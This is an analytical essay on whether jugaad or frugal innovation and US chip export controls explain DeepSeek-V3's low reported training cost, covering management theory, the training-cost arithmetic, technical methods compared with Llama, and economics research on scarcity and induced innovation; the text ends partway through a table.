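# Frugal (jugaad) innovation as an explanation of DeepSeek's efficiency

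## What is jugaad innovation, and why was DeepSeek called an example of it?

Jugaad is a colloquial Hindi word for a resourceful solution improvised from whatever is at hand. Management writers treat it as the improvised form of frugal innovation, which means creating more value with fewer resources. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its language model DeepSeek-V3 had cost about $5.6 million, on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. Commentators soon explained the low figure by arguing that scarcity leads to invention, and several, mostly in India, used the terms "frugal innovation" or "jugaad".

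### A clay refrigerator and six principles

The standard example of jugaad is a refrigerator made of clay. After the 2001 earthquake in the Indian state of Gujarat, Mansukh Prajapati, a local potter who never finished high school, saw a newspaper photograph of a smashed earthen water pot. The caption jokingly called it a poor man's fridge. Prajapati spent months experimenting and developed the Mitticool, a clay box with a glass door and a plastic tap. Water from an upper chamber seeps through the side walls and evaporates, which cools the food chamber below. The box needs no electricity, costs around $50, and sold well enough that Prajapati set up a factory and trained village women to work in it.

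*Jugaad Innovation* (Radjou, Prabhu and Ahuja, 2012) opens with this story and draws six principles from cases like it: seek opportunity in adversity, do more with less, think and act flexibly, keep it simple, include the margin (serve people whom markets usually leave out), and follow your heart. The book criticizes the research departments of large Western firms as too expensive, too rigid and too closed to outsiders. As evidence, it cites drug companies, which tripled their research spending between 1995 and 2009, to $45 billion, while the number of new drugs launched each year fell by 44 percent from its 1997 level. These figures show a poor return on research spending, but they don't show that improvisers would have found more drugs.

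The concept is also very broad. Radjou and colleagues count Benjamin Franklin's stove and Cyrus McCormick's mechanical reaper as jugaad, along with the empty soft-drink bottles in which Indian households store lentils. They give *zizhu chuangxin* as the Chinese equivalent. That phrase is usually translated as "indigenous innovation", and the Chinese government has used it since 2006 for a national policy of building up homegrown research and development, which is very different from small-scale improvisation.

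Frugal innovation is the broader term, and Radjou and Prabhu used it as the title of a second book in 2015, on Western companies. Under one scholarly definition, a frugal innovation must meet three conditions: it cuts the customer's cost by at least a third, it concentrates on core functions, and its performance matches what the purpose and place require. That can mean more performance as well as less. A car horn for India, for example, has to be sturdier than one for Europe because Indian drivers use it so much. The Mitticool meets all three conditions. It costs nearly 60 percent less than an electric fridge of the same size, has no light or freezer, and keeps food at 5 to 8 °C, which is cold enough for vegetables and milk. A cheap tablet computer doesn't qualify, because it offers the same functions as an expensive one, only slower and with a worse screen. Selling the same functions for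 less money is called cost innovation.

### DeepSeek and the chip rules

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had built High-Flyer, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* describes as one of China's top four quantitative hedge funds (funds that trade by computer model), worth $8 billion at its last valuation. High-Flyer provided all of DeepSeek's funding, and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money elsewhere. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a May 2023 interview, Liang said the fund had set up a separate company because the language models had no direct connection with trading.

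In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading H100 chip with slower links to other chips, which it could legally sell in China. In October 2023 the government changed the limits to cover the H800 too, so Chinese buyers had some months to buy it legally. According to *DeepSeek AI's Sputnik Moment* (2026), a blog essay, Chinese companies had also anticipated the controls and stockpiled the A100, an older Nvidia chip.

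DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. Investors feared that cheap training might reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of market value in one day.

### The claim and the people who made it

According to the scarcity explanation, US controls made advanced chips scarce in China, which forced DeepSeek's engineers to find new methods that made training cheap. This implies that DeepSeek would have found those methods later, or not at all, if it had had all the H100s it wanted, though people who use the explanation seldom say so. The fact that DeepSeek trained a cheap model on weakened chips does not settle whether this is true, because a company can be short of chips and good at saving them without the shortage having caused the skill.

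The Wire's *No One Is Winning the AI Race* calls scarcity the catalyst for innovation throughout history, names the export ban as the exact reason DeepSeek had to train on H800s, and presents R1 as the result. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, from the American think tank Brookings, says "Scarcity fosters innovation" and uses the claim in an argument about policy. People's Democracy (2025), an Indian party newspaper, wrote of a "Chinese frugal innovation" that had come in spite of sanctions. Harshit (2025) took the title *DeepSeek is a Classic Case Where Constraint Leads to a Frugal Innovation* from a talk by Shubhradeep Nandi, chief data scientist in the government of Andhra Pradesh. The economist Amar Bhidé brought up frugal, out-of-the-box innovations in discussing DeepSeek, but warned that the company's claims might turn out to be inaccurate (Bhide, 2025).

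In *Apply India's IT playbook to help AI businesses take off*, Matthan (2025) recalled being disappointed at the news of DeepSeek because China had shown the jugaad that Matthan had expected from India.

Navi Radjou, Jaideep Prabhu and Simone Ahuja, who wrote *Jugaad Innovation* (2012), appear not to have called DeepSeek an example of jugaad themselves. Prabhu, a Cambridge professor, now works on "frugal AI" and had an obvious opportunity to do so. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Rethinking AI* (2026), which introduces a podcast series he hosts, does not mention DeepSeek, and its examples are organisations that use existing models frugally. Other people applied the book's ideas to DeepSeek, so the label has to be checked directly against the book's principles.

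### How well DeepSeek fits the principles

The jugaad principle that best fits DeepSeek is "do more with less". *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2.8 million GPU-hours used to train V3 with the 30.8 million that Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 model took on better chips (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* puts the price of R1 for customers at 90 percent below that of o1, the OpenAI model it matched.

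Liang's own view of DeepSeek's position fits the jugaad story less well. In a July 2024 interview, five months before V3, he estimated that the best Chinese models needed about twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because their structure and training were weaker, and that this doubled again because they learned less from their data, for a total of four times the computing power for the same result (published in English as The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder*, 2025). On this estimate, the rich foreign laboratories were more frugal than the Chinese ones, and DeepSeek was trying to catch up with them.

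"Include the margin" describes DeepSeek's effect better than its intention. DeepSeek let anyone download and adapt its models, and Liang said that AI should be affordable to everyone. But he also said that winning users was not the main goal, and that prices fell because research into new model structures had happened to lower costs. Unlike Prajapati, who designed for villagers without a fridge, DeepSeek was pursuing artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work, and its cheap service was a by-product.

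DeepSeek was flexible. Nobody assigned roles, and people with an idea recruited colleagues as they needed them. One of the company's best-known methods began as a young researcher's sudden inspiration, which a team then spent months testing. Any employee could use the training clusters at any time without approval, which fits poorly with the scarcity explanation, since a firm desperately short of chips would probably ration them. Liang hired for passion and curiosity, which fits the principle "follow your heart", but so would the hiring at almost any ambitious laboratory, probably.

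DeepSeek's V3 model is too complex to fit the idea of jugaad as a simple, quick fix. Its methods, according to Sanderson and colleagues, include a mixture of experts (a design in which each token, a word or piece of a word, uses only a small part of the model), a compressed form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another), and arithmetic at mixed levels of numerical precision. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Frugal innovation* (2018), Prabhu describes the jugaad mindset as finding an unmet need and then asking whether an existing technology will meet it. *Frugal innovation* gives the example of an electrocardiogram machine that General Electric built in India from telephone keypads and a bus-ticket printer.

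Copying the structure of Meta's Llama models and building applications on it was AI's equivalent of the ticket printer. Liang's interviewer said most Chinese companies were doing this. Liang agreed that it was reasonable for anyone who wanted a product quickly, but he had decided against it for DeepSeek. In 2024, those companies were closer to practising jugaad than DeepSeek was.

The remaining principle is "seek opportunity in adversity". Asked about raising funds, Liang replied, "Our challenge has never been money; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Jugaad usually starts from a lack of money, which leads people to scavenge parts, work unpaid in the evenings and design products that poor customers can afford. The label can still be defended, since Radjou and colleagues count any severe constraint, and the chip embargo limited DeepSeek roughly as the lack of electricity limited Prajapati.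 But a firm that has plenty of money and lacks one input can hire very able people for years to work around the gap, which Prajapati could not do. Liang described the staff as graduates of top universities, doctoral candidates and young researchers. This is close to the elite in-house laboratory that the 2012 book argued against, except that DeepSeek published its findings.

Judging DeepSeek by the three conditions for frugal innovation leads to a similar conclusion. DeepSeek cut the customer's cost by far more than a third. But it did not reduce its product to a few core functions, unless one counts V3 and R1 handling only text, and it aimed for the highest performance it could reach rather than the level a particular use required. By that standard, R1 resembles the cheap tablet in kind, though it performs much better. In *Frugal AI*, Timnit Gebru (2026), founder of the Distributed AI Research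 Institute, grants that people innovate when they are constrained, but objects that DeepSeek was still one large general-purpose language model, whereas a frugal approach would build small tools for specific tasks.

### Other management readings

Two other ideas from business schools have been used to explain DeepSeek. One is disruption theory, which holds that established firms lose ground to cheap alternatives that are less advanced but adequate for many users. Choudhury, Balasubramanian and Xu (2025) apply it in *Why DeepSeek shouldn’t have been a surprise*, noting that many Chinese developers use cheaper hardware and open designs and fit their models to narrower fields. The theory accounts well for the shock to the market and does not require that Liang intended any disruption, which he said happened by accident. It fits R1 itself less well, because R1 beat o1 on several reasoning tests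 and so was more than an adequate substitute. It also does little to explain how a challenger lowers its costs, as jugaad is supposed to do.

The other reading comes from the business school INSEAD. Its *What DeepSeek Can Teach Us About Resourcefulness* defines resourcefulness as the ability to draw on knowledge and capabilities anywhere in the world without owning them. DeepSeek did build on published research, including the mixture of experts, which dates back to 1991 and which researchers elsewhere had used in large language models years before V3. But the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) credits the company's success to planned chip buying, in-house computing expertise and many incremental improvements, and adds that DeepSeek exploited gaps and lags in the export rules to get its chips. The chips and in-house expertise don't fit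 INSEAD's definition, because they were DeepSeek's own resources and it had a rich parent company to pay for them.

### Jugaad against systematic research

Critics had good reasons to object to jugaad long before DeepSeek. Radjou and colleagues admit that the word also covers ways of gaming a system. In Punjabi it first meant a makeshift truck built by bolting a diesel engine onto a cart, a type of vehicle the Indian government has banned as unsafe. Ratan Tata, who chaired the Tata Group, told the University of Cambridge that Indian business needed to combine its free-flowing jugaad with the structured Western model of research. By 2015, Prabhu and Radjou were also presenting the two approaches as complementary, a milder position than the 2012 book's claim that structured innovation was failing.

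In India the DeepSeek episode sharpened this criticism. A writer for Nasscom Community, the forum of the country's software industry association, suggested that India was overconfident in its jugaad abilities and that jugaad could not solve the problem of getting training data. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) divides frugal innovations into grassroots ones, which are contraptions assembled from assorted parts without formal science, and advanced ones, which achieve low cost through methodical engineering and current research. DeepSeek's methods clearly belong in the advanced class, but they fit it only loosely. Frugal engineering in the paper's sense starts by fixing what the user needs and then looks for the least that will supply it, whereas a laboratory pursuing general intelligence has no such fixed requirement.

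Prabhu has moved in the same direction. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How LeanSpark turns scarcity into innovation at scale* (2026) presents his current view that frugality alone has limits, especially for a country as large as India. It also introduces LeanSpark, the successor concept from his book with Priyank Narayan and Mukesh Sud. They call jugaad improvised, local and temporary, and say it often bypasses systems, while LeanSpark is deliberate, built to scale, and kept within ethical and regulatory bounds. DeepSeek's years of planned research are much closer to LeanSpark than to the clay fridge, although V3 was far from simple and "purposeful simplicity" is one of LeanSpark's four attributes.

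## What did the $5.6 million pay for, and which savings came from the chip limits?

The $5.6 million is an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the training chips for about two months. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours of the final training run by $2, an assumed hourly rent for one H800. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it did not actually pay this rent.

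### Rebuilding the figure

The final run had three stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours. The engineers then raised the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, which took another 119,000 GPU-hours. Post-training, which turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, took only 5,000.

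2.664M + 0.119M + 0.005M = 2.788M GPU-hours

2.788M × $2 = $5.576M

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are believable. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that the token uses. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so pre-training needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10^24. Epoch AI, an outside research group, ran this calculation in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* and found DeepSeek's hours "if anything high" for such a model. The company's later measurements also agree. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours.

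DeepSeek said explicitly that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments" on architectures, algorithms and data, which are trial runs that change or remove one component to measure its effect. The figure also excludes salaries and chip purchases. The cost of one excluded experiment can be roughly estimated. To check that 8-bit arithmetic did no harm, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of its predecessor, V2, on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. V2 needs 155 billion operations per token, so at V3's speed each of the two runs would take about 110,000 GPU-hours. Together they would cost about $450,000, or 8 percent of the cost of V3's pre-training.

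Only outside estimates exist for DeepSeek's total spending. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. It also estimates that the company has access to around 10,000 H800s and another 10,000 H100s, which US rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. The server estimate is nearly 290 times the $5.6 million figure, but the two measure different things. The servers last for years, and DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, share them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

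A middle figure would be the price of the V3 cluster alone. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, an earlier paper by DeepSeek's engineers on their hardware (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), gives a rule of thumb that renting from a cloud company for around two years can cost as much as buying the whole cluster. By that rule, buying 2,048 H800s that rent for $2 an hour each would cost about $72 million. This estimate is crude, but it is closer to what a newcomer would need before starting the same run.

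### Why Llama took eleven times as many GPU-hours

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, is the usual comparison because Meta published enough detail to make one. At $2 per GPU-hour, Meta's reported training time would cost $62 million. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training run.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |
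| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion | 9.8 |
| Total operations | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10.3 |
| Operations per second, per chip | 385–432 trillion | 380–430 trillion | about 1 |

Almost all of the 11.1-fold gap comes from the 9.8-fold difference in operations per token (third row). Llama's slightly larger number of tokens raises that to 10.3, which leaves only about 7 percent for everything else, such as interruptions and differences in chip speed. If V3 had needed as many operations per token as Llama, its pre-training would have cost about $52 million instead of $5.3 million.

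V3 still scored higher than Llama on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with 75.9 against 73.3. Each company tested its own model.

The last row of the table matters for the scarcity explanation because it shows that DeepSeek and Meta got about the same work out of each chip, even though DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic, which can in theory double a chip's speed, and Meta used 16-bit. Something must have offset the gain, most likely the traffic between chips. If so, all of DeepSeek's hardware engineering only brought its H800s level with Meta's H100s.

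V3 needs far fewer operations per token than Llama because it uses a mixture of experts. Llama is a dense model, which means it uses all 405 billion of its parameters to process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most of them are in small separate networks called experts. In nearly every layer, V3 scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, plus one shared expert that processes every token, so it uses only 37 billion parameters per token.

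In this design, a few experts can attract most of the tokens while the rest learn little. DeepSeek handled this by adding a small bonus or penalty to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

None of this was new in principle, and even DeepSeek's own variant, with more, smaller experts plus the shared one, dates from January 2024. Meta knew the design well and chose a dense model to make training more stable. One can read that as support for the scarcity explanation, because Meta was able to use ten times the computation for the sake of stability and DeepSeek was not. Zhao and colleagues supply some evidence for this reading. They built a network able to connect 16,384 chips but connected just over two thousand, "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

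But a shortage of chips is at best one of several reasons to choose a mixture of experts. An and colleagues date the general move to this design from GPT-4, which came from OpenAI, a company under no embargo, though OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. The H800's slow links between chips also gave engineers a reason to avoid a mixture of experts, because tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold their experts, which puts far more load on those links than a dense model would.

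### Methods tied to the slower links

The H800 computes as fast as the H100 for AI purposes, but Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, which connects the eight chips inside one machine, from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Data travels between machines over a separate network, InfiniBand, at about 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. Zhao and colleagues present several features of V3 as responses to these conditions.

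The clearest case is DeepSeek's decision to train without tensor parallelism, which splits a single large multiplication among several chips that must then exchange partial results in every layer. Meta used it across all eight chips of a machine, but DeepSeek avoided it because the reduced speed of NVLink made it inefficient. Each chip therefore had to hold more data in its own memory. The engineers made room by recomputing some intermediate values when they needed them again, and by moving a running average of the model's parameters to the machine's ordinary memory.

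DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. V3's experts in each layer sit on 64 chips in eight machines, 32 experts to a machine, so without the limit a token's eight experts could be on eight different machines. A token crosses the slow network once for each machine, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. The limit therefore halves the maximum number of crossings. The average saving is smaller, because eight experts picked at random would be on about 5.3 machines.

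It is less clear that the export rules led to the routing rule. The routing rule relieves a bottleneck in the network between machines, which DeepSeek bought at 400 gigabits per second per chip, the same speed as in Meta's cluster. The export rules slowed NVLink, and the routing rule depends on NVLink being fast, so it would have worked at least as well on H100s.

Overlapping communication with computation is the most valuable of these adaptations. Moving tokens between machines took about as long as computing on them, so doing one after the other would have left the chips idle about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, splits the work into attention, sending tokens out, expert computation, and collecting the results. It pairs a batch on its way forward through the model with another on its way back, so that one computes while the other communicates. DualPipe builds on Zero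 Bubble, a method published in 2023. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DualPipe also helps where communication is light, because it shortens the waits between stages of the model.

Overlap cut the cost of V3's pre-training roughly in half at most. Without it, pre-training might have cost $10.7 million, which is still less than a fifth of Llama's cost at the same rental price.

Finally, DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage data traffic between chips. This took up to 15 percent of the chip's processing units away from the actual computation, so it was not a saving, though people sometimes list it as one. The programming was clever, down to hand-tuned low-level instructions, but DeepSeek still asked chip makers to build separate hardware for the job so that it could use those units for computation.

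### Methods that would help on any chip

V3's multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model answers users. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, a language model stores two lists of numbers, the keys and values, for every earlier token. V3 instead stores one compressed list of 512 numbers per layer, from which it rebuilds the keys and values, plus 64 numbers to record position. At two bytes per number over 61 layers, that takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. DeepSeek introduced the method in V2, in May 2024. It does much to lower the price of the service but had very little effect on the $5.576 million training cost.

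DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic in training. Numbers stored in 8 bits take half the memory of 16-bit ones, but they cover a narrow range, so scaling them to fit one very large value can make the rest too small to store accurately. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the values passing through the model, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also found that the chips rounded too coarsely when adding long sums, with errors of nearly 2 percent in one test, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In the trial runs, the 8-bit models' training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit versions'.

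Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but no developer of a large open model had used it before V3. The rounding problem that DeepSeek worked around affects the whole chip generation, including the H100, so the export rules did not cause it. As a side effect, the method does help with the slow links between chips, because sending tokens to their experts in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the traffic.

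DeepSeek adapted multi-token prediction from work that Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta, a rich laboratory, published in 2024. During training, V3 predicts the next two tokens instead of just one, so it learns more from the same text. When V3 answers users, it can use the second prediction as a guess and check it with little extra computation. Zhao and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of these guesses passed the check, which made the output 1.8 times as fast.

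### The 2021 cluster and the 2026 model

DeepSeek's habit of economising predates the chip limits of October 2022, so the limits did not teach it. An and colleagues describe how High-Flyer kept down the cost of Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips it built in 2021. Nvidia's standard machine joined eight A100s with fast NVLink connections and gave them nine network cards. High-Flyer bought A100s as plug-in cards, at first without NVLink, and gave each group of eight a single network card. The cluster needed 122 network switches, compared with 1,320 for the standard design. The engineers estimated that it delivered about 80 percent of the standard design's performance at half the cost.

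A year before Washington imposed any chip limits, the same group chose slow links to save money and then wrote software to make up for them. When many chips train one model together, each works out corrections from its own share of the data, and the system has to add up all the corrections. Nvidia's software did this by passing data from chip to chip. High-Flyer's sent the data to each machine's ordinary processor, which did the adding while the AI chips kept computing. It moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between machines, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's. DualPipe later applied the same idea of overlapping communication with computation to experts.

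The paper dates from August 2024, so it describes the motives in retrospect. The engineers also added some of the parts for language models, including NVLink bridges between pairs of cards, well after 2021. But the cluster's basic design is enough to show that they were responding to the price of Nvidia's best equipment, which anyone could have bought.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) provides a second test. DeepSeek's engineers removed the limit on how many machines each token could be sent to, and reorganised the division of work among chips to keep training efficient. They kept multi-token prediction unchanged, made minor changes to the mixture of experts, and replaced the compressed attention with versions that compress further. In hindsight, the routing limit looks like a compromise made for one cluster, and the engineers dropped it once they could.

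DeepSeek kept overlapping communication with computation, however, and scarcity explains this technique better. V4's engineers divide the experts into small waves, so that one wave computes while the next is still receiving its tokens. They found that communication within a layer took less time than computation, so slower links need not slow the model down. They now advise chip makers to stop adding link speed once communication can finish within the computing time. Years of working with slow links, some bought by choice and some imposed, seem to have produced a method that is also useful on fast ones.

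### The distillation allegation

A rival explanation for the savings is that DeepSeek trained its model on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. Distillation is common, and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows it, but OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. Neither company published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot judge how much data was extracted or whether any of it was used to train V3.

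DeepSeek responded in September 2025, in material accompanying the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, that V3's pre-training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It said some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them on purpose. The V3 report describes distillation in post-training, but from an early model in DeepSeek's own R1 series.

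Even if the distillation allegation is true, it explains little of the $5.576 million. The number of operations in training depends on the model's design and the number of tokens, not on who wrote the text, and V3 was trained on nearly as many tokens as Llama. Post-training, where another model's answers are most useful, accounts for $10,000 of the total. Distillation could help explain why V3 was so good for its cost, and it could have saved DeepSeek some money on collecting data and paying people to write examples, but almost all of those savings would be on costs that the $5.576 million excludes.

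## Does scarcity make innovators, and AI labs, more efficient?

DeepSeek's history cannot show what the company would have done with more chips, so the scarcity explanation needs support from elsewhere. Researchers in management, economics and AI have all studied some form of it.

### Studies of firms under constraint

In *Micro-Processes of Constrained Innovation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, Doms, Weiss and Hoegl studied 60 projects in India and sub-Saharan Africa that made products such as water purifiers and mobile banking for very poor customers. They interviewed managers and founders about the obstacles the projects met and sorted the responses to those obstacles into five practices.

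Teams used different practices depending on what was constrained. When the goal was tightly limited, for instance by a very low price or users who couldn't read, they planned, stripping the product down, redefining the problem or substituting a part. When money, parts, skills or time ran short, they relied on personal contacts and quick workarounds, which some teams called jugaad. In an example from the journal's summary, *The Creativity through Constraints*, a young man delivering refrigerated medicine in a township found his first customers through his grandmother's acquaintances. Effective teams switched between planning and improvising as the obstacles changed.

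A chip embargo limits a lab's means, so by this pattern DeepSeek should mostly have improvised, but it spent years on planned research. The study also had no comparison group of well-supplied teams, so it shows how people cope with scarcity but not whether scarcity makes them more inventive.

*Creativity and Innovation under Constraints* (Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg, 2019) reviewed 145 studies from management journals. The studies on scarce resources had conflicting results. In some, firms with spare money and staff spent more on research, filed more patents and launched more products, while in others, firms with spare resources explored less. Mehta and Zhu found that just thinking about scarcity made people less likely to fixate on familiar solutions.

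Acar and colleagues reconcile these results by proposing that innovation follows an upside-down U as resources become scarcer. People with ample resources grow complacent. A moderate shortage makes the task feel like a challenge, so people look for new combinations of what they have. In a severe shortage, they lack the time, skills and equipment to experiment, and they stop taking risks. A few studies found such a curve directly, for spare resources in firms and for time pressure on employees.

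Nobody knows where the curve peaks for a particular firm, so one can fit any outcome to it afterwards by placing successes near the peak and failures beyond it. Acar and colleagues add that radical projects often need more freedom in their resources than incremental ones, so the best level of scarcity may be quite low for a laboratory pursuing general intelligence.

The largest test of frugal innovation found a smaller role for scarcity than the case studies did. *Rare gems or mundane practice?* (Ploeg, Knoben and colleagues, 2020) used World Bank surveys of 32,897 firms in 36 countries across Africa, Latin America and Asia. The firms rated how badly six problems, including unreliable electricity and lack of finance, held them back, and about 10,000 described a recent innovation. Firms short of resources were more likely to make their own operations frugal, but only if they had experienced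 managers. The effect was weaker where the whole region had the same shortages. Shortages had no effect on whether firms made frugal products for customers. Most of the innovations were ordinary efficiency upgrades, such as a machine that used less energy.

The result for experienced managers fits DeepSeek, whose parent company had been economising on hardware since 2021. But it also means that experience explains some of the efficiency that commentators attributed to the shortage.

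### Induced innovation

Economists have a version of this idea called induced innovation, the hypothesis that scarcity of an input steers invention towards saving it. John Hicks proposed it in 1932. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that scarce labour had made nineteenth-century American factories mechanise faster than British ones.

Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, showed that the answer depends on how new technology changes labour's marginal product, the extra output from one more worker. Let output be Y(L, θ), where L is the amount of labour and θ is the level of technology.

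∂²Y/∂L∂θ < 0: scarce labour encourages better technology

∂²Y/∂L∂θ > 0: scarce labour discourages it

The expression measures how much an improvement in technology raises or lowers the value of an extra worker, and equally how much an extra worker raises or lowers the value of that improvement. A machine that takes over workers' tasks lowers the value of an extra worker, so it is most useful where workers are scarce, while a tool that makes every worker more productive is most useful where there are many workers to use it.

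Acemoglu also describes a case where scarcity brings no advance. If competing firms choose their own technology and their choices don't affect one another, they have already picked the one that yields the most, so a small forced change adds nothing. A shortage can help only if something had kept firms from making the best choice. That could be complacency, as the management researchers suggest, or the fact that competitors share the benefit of a discovery.

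DeepSeek's methods resemble the tool more than the machine, because they get more work out of each chip. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, gives an illustrative example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. On these figures, a method that doubles efficiency adds about six percentage points at any budget, so a poor laboratory gains as many points as a rich one. The rich laboratory can save more money, however, because the same method saves $50 million on a $100 million model and $5 million on a $10 million model.

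A laboratory can improve its models with more chips or better methods, but an embargo that stops it from buying more chips leaves only better methods. DeepSeek therefore plausibly put a larger share of its effort into saving compute (computing power) than it otherwise would have. That would change the direction of invention, but not necessarily increase the total amount. In Acemoglu's model, scarcity of an input always tilts technology against that input, even where it slows technical advance overall.

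The best historical evidence that scarcity redirects innovation comes from Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), which uses the American Civil War as a natural experiment. In 1860 the United States supplied 77 percent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 percent. When the war disrupted the American supply, British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had small seeds that clung to the fibre.

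Inventors reacted within a year. Hanlon's 2014 draft tracks patents on three kinds of machine that removed seeds and dirt. Before the war, these patents made up 4 to 6 percent of those for preparing and spinning cotton. Their share peaked at more than 15 percent in 1863 and was back at 6 percent by 1867. Their number roughly tripled relative to patents on 19 other kinds of spinning technology. Dobson & Barlow, a manufacturer that had made no cotton gins before the war, went through four designs in about four years. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22 percent of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 15.5 to 17.9 percent by 1866–68.

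These inventors were mostly adapting machines to Indian cotton, an inferior substitute they could still buy, rather than finding ways to use less American cotton. The H800 was a similar substitute for DeepSeek, and the company's work on slow chip links fits the pattern well. Hanlon has weaker evidence that total invention rose. Patents for preparing and spinning increased as a group, but the other 19 technologies in the comparison showed no rise, and neither did patents in other fields. The new machines eased the shortage, but the cotton industry's output still fell by as much as half.

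### Saving compute takes compute

An inventor could design a cotton gin without using much cotton, but AI researchers usually need compute to test a method for saving compute. A shortage of chips can therefore also slow the search for such methods.

The amount of computation needed to develop an algorithmic innovation varies enormously. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the computation in each original paper's experiments. A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine needed almost no computation, because most of these reach the same mathematical result more efficiently, so they need no trial training to check the model's quality. The inventors of the transformer, the basic design of modern language models, used a single machine with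 eight older chips.

By this measure, DeepSeek had more than enough chips to do inventive research, but so did its richer competitors. Barnett traced 17 innovations in V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. The other twelve came from elsewhere, and some, such as the transformer, came from laboratories that were not under an embargo.

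Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger sizes, which can take far more computing. For example, one of the two training runs in DeepSeek's trial of 8-bit arithmetic took roughly 110,000 GPU-hours, or more than a year and a half on eight chips. Among innovations that needed trial training, the computation required rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett acknowledges that researchers short of chips might adapt by running smaller tests and stopping bad ones sooner.

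Small tests can mislead, however, because some methods help only in large models. Sanderson and colleagues call these methods compute-dependent, and those that help at every size compute-independent. They measure a method's gain by how many times more computation a model would need to do equally well without it. They estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, and class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods they measured had gains of only about 1.7 times each.

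They also trained two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and added one method at a time. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the model in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (record the order of words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
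| Both of these plus FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (stores less data per token) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

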